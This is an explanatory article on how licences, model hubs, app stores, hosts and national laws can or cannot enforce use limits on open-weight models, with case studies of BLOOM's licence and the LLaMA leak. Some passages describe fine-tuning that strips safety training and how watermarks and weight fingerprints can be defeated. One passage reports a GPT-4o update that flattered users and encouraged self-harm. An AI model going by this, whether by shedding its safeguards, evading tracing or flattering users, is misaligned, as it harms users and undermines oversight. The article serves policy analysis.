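# Enforcing limits on open-weight AI models: licences, model hubs, app stores, hosting companies and national laws

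## Open weights, self-hosting and the four ways of enforcing a limit

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers, the sites that distribute models, app stores, hosting companies and governments have tried to set value limits on such models, meaning rules about what people may use a model for or make it say. For example, a developer may forbid using its model for harassment, and a government may forbid text that incites violence or insults the government. How far anyone can enforce such a rule against people who have their own copy of a model depends on what the copy is and what it takes to run it.

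### What a developer hands over

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model and adjust each number in small steps to improve the model's predictions. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's note to companies that want to use these models, defines weights as the numerical settings a model learns in training, which shape how it responds. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model produces an answer by doing arithmetic with them and the user's text. Anyone who has the weights and a program to run them therefore has a working model and needs nothing more from the developer. Self-hosting means running the model on hardware one owns or rents instead of using the developer's service.

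Most developers do not release their training data or training code, so "open-weight" describes these releases better than "open source". Outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch without the data and code, but few need to, because they can fine-tune it. This means continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples they choose, which changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as typical purposes. The result is a derivative model, which its maker can publish and others can fine-tune again.

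Fine-tuning can change a model's apparent values as readily as its vocabulary. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but the refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behaviour. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious. They count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Well-meaning users have also weakened a model's safety training without noticing, according to research cited by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) in *Beyond the Binary*.

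Not every user needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a capable team can remove them and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

### Why the developer cannot recall or watch it

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to keep the most capable systems closed, notes that a company running a model on its own servers can monitor and rate-limit use, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The company loses these controls over any copy that someone downloads.

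In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for everyone using its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site that stores and distributes models uploaded by others). They know of no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the downloaded copies.

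A hub can still delete its own copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats removal as a significant barrier to many casual users, who will not search further, but a weak one to motivated people, who can find the model elsewhere or already have a copy.

Monitoring works little better, since a self-hosted model need not send any data back to its developer. Developers can try to put a watermark in the model's output or a fingerprint in its weights, so that investigators can trace a text or a derivative model to its source. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both with some effort. A mark that survives helps only if the developer can see the derivative model or its output.

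### How size decides who needs a host

The space a model takes up follows from two numbers, its count of parameters and the precision at which the file stores each one:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB). At 16 bits, a common precision for training, the same model takes 16 GB. People lower the precision to save space, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 500 GB.

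Real files are somewhat larger. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of new models, lists Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 594 GB in a 4-bit format. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the successor, again with 4-bit weights. The formula gives 1.4 terabytes (TB) for that model, but the download is 1.56 TB. Most of the difference arises because low-precision formats store scaling factors beside the weights and developers usually leave some parts of a model at higher precision.

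The obstacle is memory rather than disk space, which is cheap. To answer at a comfortable speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory, with room to spare for the conversation. An ordinary home computer can hold four gigabytes of weights. For Kimi K3, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 calculated in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) that it would take 25 Mac minis with 64 GB each just to hold the weights. They would still run slowly because they lack fast links between them. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), but this reduces the calculation and not the memory required, since any of the other parameters may be needed for the next token.

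Running a trillion-parameter model usually requires rented servers, but some people have done it on Macs. Willison reports that Kimi K2 Thinking ran at about 15 tokens a second on two desktop Macs with 512 GB of memory each, which he prices at $10,000 apiece. Another enthusiast ran a later trillion-parameter Kimi model on a single 128 GB Mac at 1.7 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. A group with $20,000 that can tolerate slow output can do without a hosting company if only a few people use the model at once, but not if it wants to serve thousands.

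Small models also keep improving. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models of any size about four months behind the best closed ones. A group that wants a chatbot to repeat its doctrine fluently probably does not need a hosting company now, although it will need one for the foreseeable future if it wants the strongest available system.

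### Four channels

There are four ways to enforce a value limit. First, a developer can write the limit into the licence, either as a use clause (a term that forbids certain uses) or by referring to its acceptable use policy (its list of forbidden uses). Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, also require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the clauses with it. Second, a model hub can refuse to store a model or can gate it, which means letting people download it only after they accept terms, give their identity or get approval. Third, app stores and hosting companies can reject the product built on the model. Fourth, a state can pass laws that apply in the deploying jurisdiction, the country whose law applies where the model runs or where people receive its output.

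| Channel | Who holds the lever | What it acts on | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer that released the model | A contract: the terms a user accepted | End of the permission to use the model; a lawsuit |
| Model hub | The company that runs the hub | A file: the copy on the hub's servers | Gating, takedown, closure of the uploader's account |
| App store or host | The store; the company that rents out servers | An app or a server | Removal of the app; end of the hosting service |
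| Law | Legislators, regulators, prosecutors and courts | A person or a company | Fines, court orders, prison |

These channels overlap. A regulator who cannot find a model's users may order an app store or host to enforce the limit instead. A developer can do something similar by contract. Willison quotes a term in Kimi K3's licence that requires a business selling access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The term concerns money rather than values, but it applies to identifiable companies with a lot to lose, and a developer could impose a value limit on them in the same way. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main points of control left after release. The number of hosts limits how well this works. When Kimi K3's weights came out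 in July 2026, seven providers already offered it through a single marketplace, so a customer turned away by one could try the others.

Self-hosting removes the intermediary. Cooley warns its corporate readers that whoever runs a model on their own systems also becomes responsible for monitoring its use and safeguarding against inappropriate content. This is a compliance burden for a bank, but it also means that a group whose norms are in dispute moderates itself.

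### An invented community

Suppose a community called the Enclave has five thousand members in several countries. Its members believe that wives should obey their husbands and that people who leave deserve contempt. They want an assistant for their homes and schools that answers in line with these beliefs. A few members who can program download an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model and fine-tune it on the community's sermons and rulings. When a wife asks about taking a job, the fine-tuned model answers that she should seek her husband's permission. It also describes named former members as traitors. The original developer's acceptable use policy forbids demeaning people because of their sex, and laws in some members' countries may cover what the model writes about former members.

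The Enclave can offer its model to members as an app in the major app stores. This is the most convenient arrangement but also the most exposed to enforcement, because the store reviews the app and can remove it at any time.

The Enclave can run a website instead. If it rents servers, the hosting company can take the site down. Even if it owns them, it still depends on other companies for an internet connection and a web address, and the machines have to be in a building that some country's authorities can enter.

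The Enclave can instead hand out the file. The four-gigabyte file takes a little over five minutes to download at 100 megabits a second, and it fits on a cheap memory stick. Each household then runs the model on its own computer, offline if it likes. If the programmers had chosen a trillion-parameter model, the download would take about eleven hours and hardly any household could run it, so the Enclave would be more likely to need a website and a host.

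None of this depends on what the norms are. If dissidents fine-tuned a model to discuss topics their government censors, they would have the same three arrangements to choose from, with the same weak points.

People disagree about whether anyone should try to impose limits on such a community. One argument for open release, which Tse and colleagues set out, is that it spreads the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories and brings in other perspectives. A supporter of this argument can say that the Enclave is one of those perspectives, that its members have freedom of conscience and association, and that any power strong enough to reach a file in a private home will reach the dissidents' file too. Those who want limits are thinking of people who never chose the arrangement: the girls in the Enclave's schools, and the former members whom others learn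 from the model to despise.

Whether to enforce a limit depends largely on whether the harm stays among consenting adults, how far one trusts whoever writes the limit, and what the model adds to the sermons that members heard anyway. Specialists call the added risk the marginal risk of a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

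### Three meanings of "bind"

The question of whether a limit binds the Enclave can include up to three questions: whether its members have a duty to respect the limit, whether anyone with a means of enforcing it can detect a breach, and whether that person can then apply a sanction.

Duty is the least certain of these when a model has passed through several hands. The programmers accepted a licence when they downloaded the original, but a member who copied the derivative from a cousin's memory stick never did, and it is legally unclear whether the licence binds her. It is also unsettled who should be responsible for a model that somebody has modified for harmful purposes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

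A duty may exist that nobody can enforce. Özcan and colleagues judge that developers often have limited ability to enforce their licences. If the Enclave runs its website openly from a country where its speech is lawful, a regulator in another country can read every page and establish that the site breaks that regulator's own national law, but have nobody it can fine. Conversely, a hosting company can drop the Enclave as a customer if its contract allows, even though no court has found that any member broke the law.

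Detection is the hardest of the three once the model is a file on members' computers. The app store can check only the app, and the model hub can check only the upload and the uploader's description. Nobody outside the household sees a conversation on an offline laptop, so a breach there is discovered only if a member tells someone, the text is passed around, or the police seize the machine for another reason.

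## BLOOM and the responsible AI licences: the clauses, the law behind them and their loss downstream

### From "Good, not Evil" to use clauses

Programmers put moral limits into software licences before anyone did so for AI models. The licence of JSON, a widely used data format, gives almost unlimited permission but adds that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) cites this clause as hard to enforce, because most users can persuade themselves that they are doing nothing evil. The paper proposes clauses that name particular uses instead.

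Contractor and colleagues first circulated their proposal for responsible AI licences in 2020. A developer who worried about misuse could then either publish a model without restrictions or hold it back, as OpenAI initially did with the full version of its language model GPT-2. Many organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, but outsiders could not enforce them. Contractor and colleagues argued that a licence would let a developer share a model widely and still have a legal claim against someone who misused it.

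To show that this was practical, they turned existing principles into clauses. The AI principles in the Montreal Declaration oppose imitating people with AI to damage their reputation, so they drafted a clause forbidding this. They based other clauses on a model's technical limits. For example, the licence of a weather model trained only on data from the north-eastern United States would forbid using it to forecast the weather anywhere else.

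The proposal left detection and enforcement to the developer. Contractor and colleagues suggested annual audits or periodic reports where violations are hard to detect, and the threat of a lawsuit where the developer cannot cut off access. Audits may work with a business customer, but a developer can hardly audit an anonymous person who has downloaded the model.

### What the BLOOM licence forbids

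In 2022 BigScience, a research collaboration, released BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters, under a licence of this kind. According to Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the initiative that promotes these licences wrote it together with BigScience. The licence that BigScience (2022) published forbids anyone to use BLOOM or a derivative model:

1. to break any applicable law or regulation;
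2. to exploit or harm minors;
3. to generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others;
4. to generate or spread personal information that could be used to harm someone;
5. to generate or spread text without stating clearly that a machine wrote it;
6. to defame, disparage or harass others;
7. to impersonate others;
8. to make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create binding obligations;
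9. to discriminate against or harm people because of their social behaviour or predicted personality;
10. to exploit a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or mental characteristics, so as to distort its members' behaviour in a way likely to cause harm;
11. to discriminate against people because of legally protected characteristics;
12. to give medical advice or interpret medical results;
13. to produce information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, such as predictions of who will commit fraud.

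If the Enclave, the invented community in the previous section, had built its assistant on BLOOM, it would have broken the sixth rule whenever the assistant called a former member a traitor. It would probably also have broken the eleventh, which covers uses that have the effect of discriminating, whether or not anyone intended it.

BigScience wrote that it "does not aim to impose its values on potential users". But the licence's first rule brings in the values of any government whose law applies. In a country that bans insulting the president, a dissident who uses BLOOM to satirise the president breaks the licence as well as the law.

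The fifth rule also applies to people BigScience probably did not have in mind. When yjernite invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one user objected that this rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography. Researchers in this field hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and a notice that a machine wrote the text would draw attention to it.

Anyone who shares BLOOM or a derivative has to include the use restrictions in the agreement that governs the copy, tell recipients about them and hand over the licence. The distributor can largely choose the other terms. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes a related licence that also allows any terms for a derivative as long as they include the use clauses. Under BLOOM's licence, a new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform like BLOOM counts as a derivative, and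 letting people use the model through a website counts as distribution. The duty to pass on the restrictions would therefore apply whether the Enclave offered its members an app, a website or a file.

The termination terms are much weaker. The patent licence ends if the user sues someone for patent infringement over the model. The copyright licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and no term ends it when a user breaks one of the 13 rules. BigScience also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. It reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no technical means of doing so once a copy has been downloaded.

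### Condition or promise

A developer can try to enforce a use clause under copyright law or contract law. If obeying the clause is a condition of the copyright licence, a user who breaks it loses permission to copy and adapt the model, and further copying infringes copyright. If the clause is only a promise, which lawyers call a covenant, a user who breaks it has broken a contract but keeps that permission.

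| | Licence condition | Contractual promise |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer need copyright in the weights? | Yes | No, although US copyright law may override the promise |
| Whom does it bind? | Anyone who copies, adapts or distributes the model | Only those who agreed to it |
| What can the developer usually get? | A court order to stop; damages, in some US cases without proof of loss; removal of copies by hosts | Compensation for a loss it can prove; less often, a court order |

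US courts have treated some terms of open-source software licences as conditions, and the leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) cites it alongside a 2010 ruling that limits the principle. Under that ruling, breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected with one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or adapt the work.

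BLOOM's licence is ambiguous about whether its use restrictions are conditions or promises. People may distribute the model "provided that" they pass on the restrictions, which is typical wording for a condition. The list of forbidden uses begins "You agree not to use", which sounds like a promise, although the whole copyright grant is "subject to" the licence's terms. BigCode, a later project that released models for writing code, removed the doubt by making compliance with its restrictions "a condition to the grants".

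Clearer drafting may not be enough, given the 2010 ruling. Distribution is one of the copyright owner's rights, so BigScience would have a better copyright case against someone who shares BLOOM without its clauses than against someone who uses a lawfully downloaded copy to harass a neighbour. The clauses are meant to prevent such harassment, but it has little to do with copyright.

### Whether copyright protects weights

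A licence condition works only if copyright protects the weights. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think US copyright law probably does not protect model weights.

Copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register text or images that a machine generated from a prompt, and compares the person who wrote the prompt to someone instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply this comparison to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets billions of weights, and nobody decides the value of any particular one. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which may include weights because they serve only to turn an input into an output.

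A developer could object that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though a machine generates it and hardly anyone can read it. People who download a model also copy the whole file, whereas defendants in many functional-software cases copied only a part, such as an interface. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of text a programmer wrote, and that weights are not translated from any such text. The distinction is sensible, but they support it by analogy, not with a ruling about weights.

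A developer might also try to rely on rights in the training data, but most developers collected the data from the internet and do not own it. A developer could claim copyright in its selection of the data, but taking nearly everything available involves little creative choice. It could also argue that the weights contain copies of works it does own. Authors and publishers who are suing AI companies make a similar argument about their own works, so a developer who made it would support their case.

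The software that runs the model probably has copyright protection, and its claim is stronger than that of any other part of the release. However, BigScience did not apply the use restrictions to BLOOM's accompanying code, and a user can usually run the weights with other software.

Some people who write licences share these doubts. Michael Dolan, who leads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, said in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) that a file of weights is "basically data". Henderson and Lemley's analysis covers only the United States, but they cite scholars who have raised similar problems under Canadian and EU law.

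### Whom a contract reaches

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract. US courts readily enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, and a page that makes people click "I agree" before downloading a model meets this standard. But as Henderson and Lemley point out, a contract binds only the people who made it, while IP rights apply against everyone.

If the programmers accepted BLOOM's licence, fine-tuned the model and gave out copies without mentioning the restrictions, they broke their agreement, and BigScience could in principle sue them. The Enclave member who copied the model from her cousin's memory stick made no such agreement. If copyright protects the weights, she still needs a licence to copy them and can be sued if she breaks its conditions. If it doesn't, she probably has no obligations to BigScience under the licence, whatever she uses the model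 for.

The duty to pass on the clauses addresses this problem by creating a new agreement each time someone shares the model. If one person leaves the clauses out, the duty fails for everyone who later gets the model through that person. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with altered or missing licence terms, and that Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose licence restricts its use, was available through another company's page that showed no terms. BigScience also forbade harmful uses of the text that BLOOM produces, but a stranger who finds that text online has no contract with BigScience.

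Even a valid contract may conflict with copyright law. In the United States, contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict material that Congress left free for anyone to use.

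Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary two-party contract survives because, unlike copyright, it depends on an agreement. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was a claim about copying and that copyright law overrode it.

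A licence clause that bans harassment should do better in court than one that bans copying. Henderson and Lemley expect that some courts would treat the harassment ban as a rule about conduct and uphold it. But they think use clauses could be in danger if courts followed Judge William Alsup's 2024 decision in California against X, formerly Twitter, which had sued a company for collecting public posts. Alsup held that X was using its standard terms to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the federal one. He added that privacy laws would not raise this problem, and Henderson and Lemley argue that genuine rules against harm deserve the same treatment.

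They think other statutes are unlikely to help. For example, the US ban on breaking digital locks hardly applies to a file that anyone may download.

### Lawsuits, deterrence and the case for use clauses

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a use clause, despite clear cases of misuse. Licences for Stable Diffusion prohibit harassment, yet many people have used modified versions to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites over such images in August 2024, under a state law on unfair business practices. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues still described use clauses as untested in court.

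Cost does not fully explain this, since some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. The developer is also seldom the victim. A fake image harms the person it depicts, and the developer would have difficulty proving a loss of its own. Henderson and Lemley add that many AI companies trained their models on websites whose terms forbade it. A company that wins strict enforcement of online terms may have the ruling used against it, and a loss may weaken such terms for everyone. In a collaboration, it may also be unclear who would pay for a lawsuit, as with BLOOM, whose licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor.

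The original case for use clauses relied on deterrence as well as lawsuits. Contractor and colleagues expected the clauses to deter companies, because company lawyers check the licence of every tool the company adopts and avoid risks even when a lawsuit is unlikely. Open-source licences already work this way on organisations with something to lose. In 2021 the social network Truth Social published its source code after the makers of Mastodon, whose software it had used, complained of a licence breach.

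Some evidence of such caution about AI licences comes from Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, who told TechTarget that use restrictions are hard to interpret and create legal risk. But the companies most likely to worry about a clause against harassment are probably the least likely to harass anyone. The deterrent is probably weakest for small groups and individuals who run a model in private. It also makes law-abiding companies avoid the model altogether, which gives developers a reason to drop the clauses.

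California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of large generative systems to include a hidden marker in the systems' output and to require licensees by contract to preserve this function. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The Act does not give the developer a way to find or switch off a private copy.

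Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly. They regret that developers may lose a tool against misuse, but they do not want companies to make law by posting terms on a website. Such terms can forbid competition or discourage research as easily as they can forbid harassment. For example, the image company Midjourney threatened to collect money from users who infringed copyright while researchers were testing whether its model would produce infringing images. It removed the threat after researchers complained.

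### What happens to the clauses downstream

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tried to measure how often licence terms survive as people build on models. They collected the records of 1,627,519 models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face up to April 2025. They then searched Python programs on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. To exclude programs that only mentioned a model in a comment, they checked for commands that load one. This left 136,375 code repositories using 6,999 models.

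They ran a licence scanner on each repository and checked the result against the model's licence, using a table of compatible licences. They classed 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository (35.5%) as violations. In 109,214 of these, the model had a machine-learning licence, the category that includes licences with use clauses, and the repository had permissive terms such as MIT or Apache. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences led to a repository that also had one. By comparison, 25.3% of links kept strong copyleft terms, which require people to share derivatives under the same licence.

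The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the compatibility table. The rate was 3.2% with a table from the European Commission and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably reply that those tables were made for ordinary software and don't cover use clauses. Still, their own table contains a legal judgement that is open to question. The programs they searched for typically contain the model's name and a command to load it, but not necessarily the weights. When someone runs such a program, it can fetch the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. The programmer may have put an MIT label only on the program, which they are entitled to license. Jewitt and colleagues note that machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms even when its own code has another licence. It is less clear whether BLOOM's licence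 requires this of someone who distributes a program without the model, because the duty concerns agreements about the model and its derivatives.

A changed label also does not show that anyone misused a model, because the audit did not examine what people did with the programs. A hospital's scheduling program may omit the clauses and harm nobody, and keeping the licence does not prevent someone from using a model for harassment. The audit does suggest that many users never see the original terms. Under contract law, a person who had no notice of a term has usually not agreed to it, so missing labels weaken the developer's case against a later user who does cause harm.

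A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined models whose licences have no use clauses. It traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, all three parts had an MIT, Apache or BSD label. These licences require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. Yet 95.8% of the models and 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% of the models had both the text and a notice. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. Of the applications built on models with complete documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

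Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who use such models may fall outside the licence and infringe copyright. That risk exists only if copyright protects the weights. The audit did not study use clauses, but its findings are relevant to them. If so few people copy a short notice, probably few would write 13 restrictions into a new agreement and require their users to obey them. Much of the loss that the first audit found may come from carelessness about licences in general rather than hostility to the clauses.

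The 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues examined the adoption of use clauses, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether people obey them. The study used data from 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and from an online tool that lets developers assemble a licence. The tool had 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones, and people made 308 licences with it in 14 months. Deception, breaking the law and malware were among the most popular subjects, while people chose clauses about death or bodily harm least often.

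The study could not measure whether users obey the clauses and could only describe the tools missing for checking. Existing scanners can find a model or a piece of code in a program but cannot detect whether the program's users are harassing someone. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public place for complaints, fingerprints in models and watermarks in output. Complaints could work where the harm is public, but a determined user can defeat fingerprints and watermarks.

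### The move to MIT and Apache terms

Use clauses spread quickly at first. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, found RAIL licences on 1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and on 24% (41,700 models) in January 2024. Image generators accounted for much of the increase, because Stable Diffusion had such a licence. The four developers they interviewed wanted to share their work but worried about how people might use it. One said they lacked the resources to write their own licence.

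By 2025 more models had use clauses, but they made up a smaller share of licensed models. The 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues found that 12.1% of licensed models had RAIL licences and 61.5% had open-source licences. Almost 650,000 of the 1.7 million models had a licence, so 12.1% is nearly 80,000 models. Jewitt and colleagues, using a broader category, counted 114,797 models in April 2025, or 19% of those with a licence. Neither category exactly matches the one used in 2024, but both shares are below the earlier 24%.

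These counts give a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. Among the prominent families, McDuff and colleagues listed Meta's Llama (through its acceptable use policy), Google's Gemma, Falcon, MiniMax-01 and Tencent's Hunyuan-large as having use clauses in 2025. Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi had open-source licences without them. DeepSeek included use clauses in the licence for V3 but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion with use clauses, then switched to an open-source licence and later returned to use clauses.

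The best available count for 2026 comes from Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk. According to TechTarget, he examined 68 models in May 2026, of which 40 were not closed. Under a classification that the G7 countries' digital ministers published in June, half of the 40 qualified as "open weights" and the other half only as "weights available", a category for models with more restrictive terms. At most about 20 of the 40 therefore had use clauses. The true number is probably lower, because a licence can also be classed as "weights available" for commercial restrictions, such as the revenue threshold in Kimi K3's licence described in the previous section.

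Nvidia has also replaced its own licence wording with OpenMDW, a licence for AI models from the Linux Foundation, which released version 1.1 in May 2026. OpenMDW covers copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights, so it gives users permission whichever of these turns out to apply to weights. It has no clauses restricting use. Users must keep the licence and notices with the model, and they lose their rights if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright.

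Most explanations for these changes come from outsiders. Dolan thinks Nvidia wanted a simple, widely understood licence so that it would no longer have to answer users' questions. Fontana's complaint about unfamiliar restrictions suggests a similar motive, since a developer that wants businesses to adopt its model has to satisfy their lawyers. McDuff and colleagues attribute the switching partly to uncertainty about clauses that are neither standardised nor tested in court. Contractor and colleagues foresaw the commercial problem in 2022, citing research showing that permissive licences attract more contributors and can draw people away from restrictive competitors. Some developers still ask for restraint without making it binding. Microsoft, for example, released Phi under an open-source licence with guidance to obey the law and take care in high-risk uses.

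A group like the Enclave can choose a model under MIT or Apache terms, which contain no use clause to break, and the developer cannot add one to that release later. In April 2024, Microsoft published the language model WizardLM 2 under the Apache licence, then quickly deleted it because Microsoft had skipped its test for toxic output. People had already downloaded and shared the model, and Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* that Microsoft could not withdraw their permission.

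Gagnon and colleagues propose a new kind of licence that would let a developer add restrictions, require an update or end the permission. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply, for example 30 days. Everyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the notice. Gagnon and colleagues concede that licence files alone are unlikely to carry a change to every user, and they want model hubs and licence scanners to help. Their proposal would give developers a right that BigScience did not reserve, but it would still depend on the same uncertain copyright in weights and on each person in the chain passing on the terms.

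## Meta's Llama: the gated release, the leak and the Chinese military's use

BigScience let anyone download BLOOM and relied on the licence to limit how they used it. Meta at first chose who could download Llama. After the model leaked, Meta opened downloads to almost everyone, under an acceptable use policy. Researchers tied to China's military later built a tool on a Llama model, although the policy bans military use.

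### The release and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. Researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could request the weights if they accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta decided requests case by case, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

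A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central copy for a company to delete. Someone also asked Meta, on the company's GitHub page, to add a BitTorrent link there. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models take about 236 GB, a five-hour download at 100 megabits a second. The smallest takes only 3.5 GB at 4 bits, and within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran it on a laptop.

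Meta kept its release strategy at first. A spokesperson told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the company still thought the strategy balanced responsibility and openness. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what had gone wrong. In the letter, quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, they wrote that Meta's vetting seemed minimal and that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight".

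### What the copyright notices removed

People soon put copies of LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act lets a site that stores its users' files avoid liability for infringing ones if it removes them promptly once the copyright owner complains. The owner does not need a court order.

Meta (2023) sent one of these notices to GitHub on 20 March through a contractor, OpSec Online. Meta named one project, a tool for downloading the weights, and claimed that most of its forks (copies in other users' accounts) infringed in the same way. When a project has more than 100 forks and the complainant makes that claim, GitHub can act against all of them together. GitHub applied Meta's notice to 403 repositories.

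The notice described Meta as the owner of the rights in LLaMA. Henderson and Lemley doubt that US copyright covers weights, but the procedure lets a company act on such a claim without first testing it in court. A user who disagrees can send a counter-notice, and the site then normally restores the files after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. A counter-notice would have exposed the user to a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies, but by suing, Meta would have risked a ruling that nobody owns the copyright in a model.

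The notices therefore worked well against sites whose operators had a legal department and an address. However, the download tool only fetched the weights from elsewhere, so removing all 403 repositories from GitHub would not delete any copies of LLaMA. The notices could not remove copies circulating by BitTorrent or already on people's disks.

### What a gate can and can't do

Gating gave Meta a list of people who had asked for the model and agreed to its terms. If one of them had sold a product based on LLaMA, Meta would have known whom to pursue and could have shown the agreement as evidence. Gating also kept the weights from people who were only curious for the week before the leak, and some of them probably never looked for the leaked copy.

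A gate works poorly as a way of keeping a file secret, because one dishonest or careless recipient is enough. Suppose each approved person has a chance *p* of leaking the file, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is 63% with a thousand recipients and over 99% with five thousand. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the senators' complaint about vetting was only partly fair. Stricter vetting lowers *p*, but if a developer wants thousands of researchers to study its model, *p* must be extremely small for a leak to be unlikely.

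A leak also removes the other benefits of gated release. A person who downloads the file by BitTorrent has not given Meta a name or accepted any agreement, and it is doubtful whether the licence binds them. If Meta gives every applicant an identical file, it can't tell from a leaked copy who leaked it. Even if it could, punishing that person would not recover the copies.

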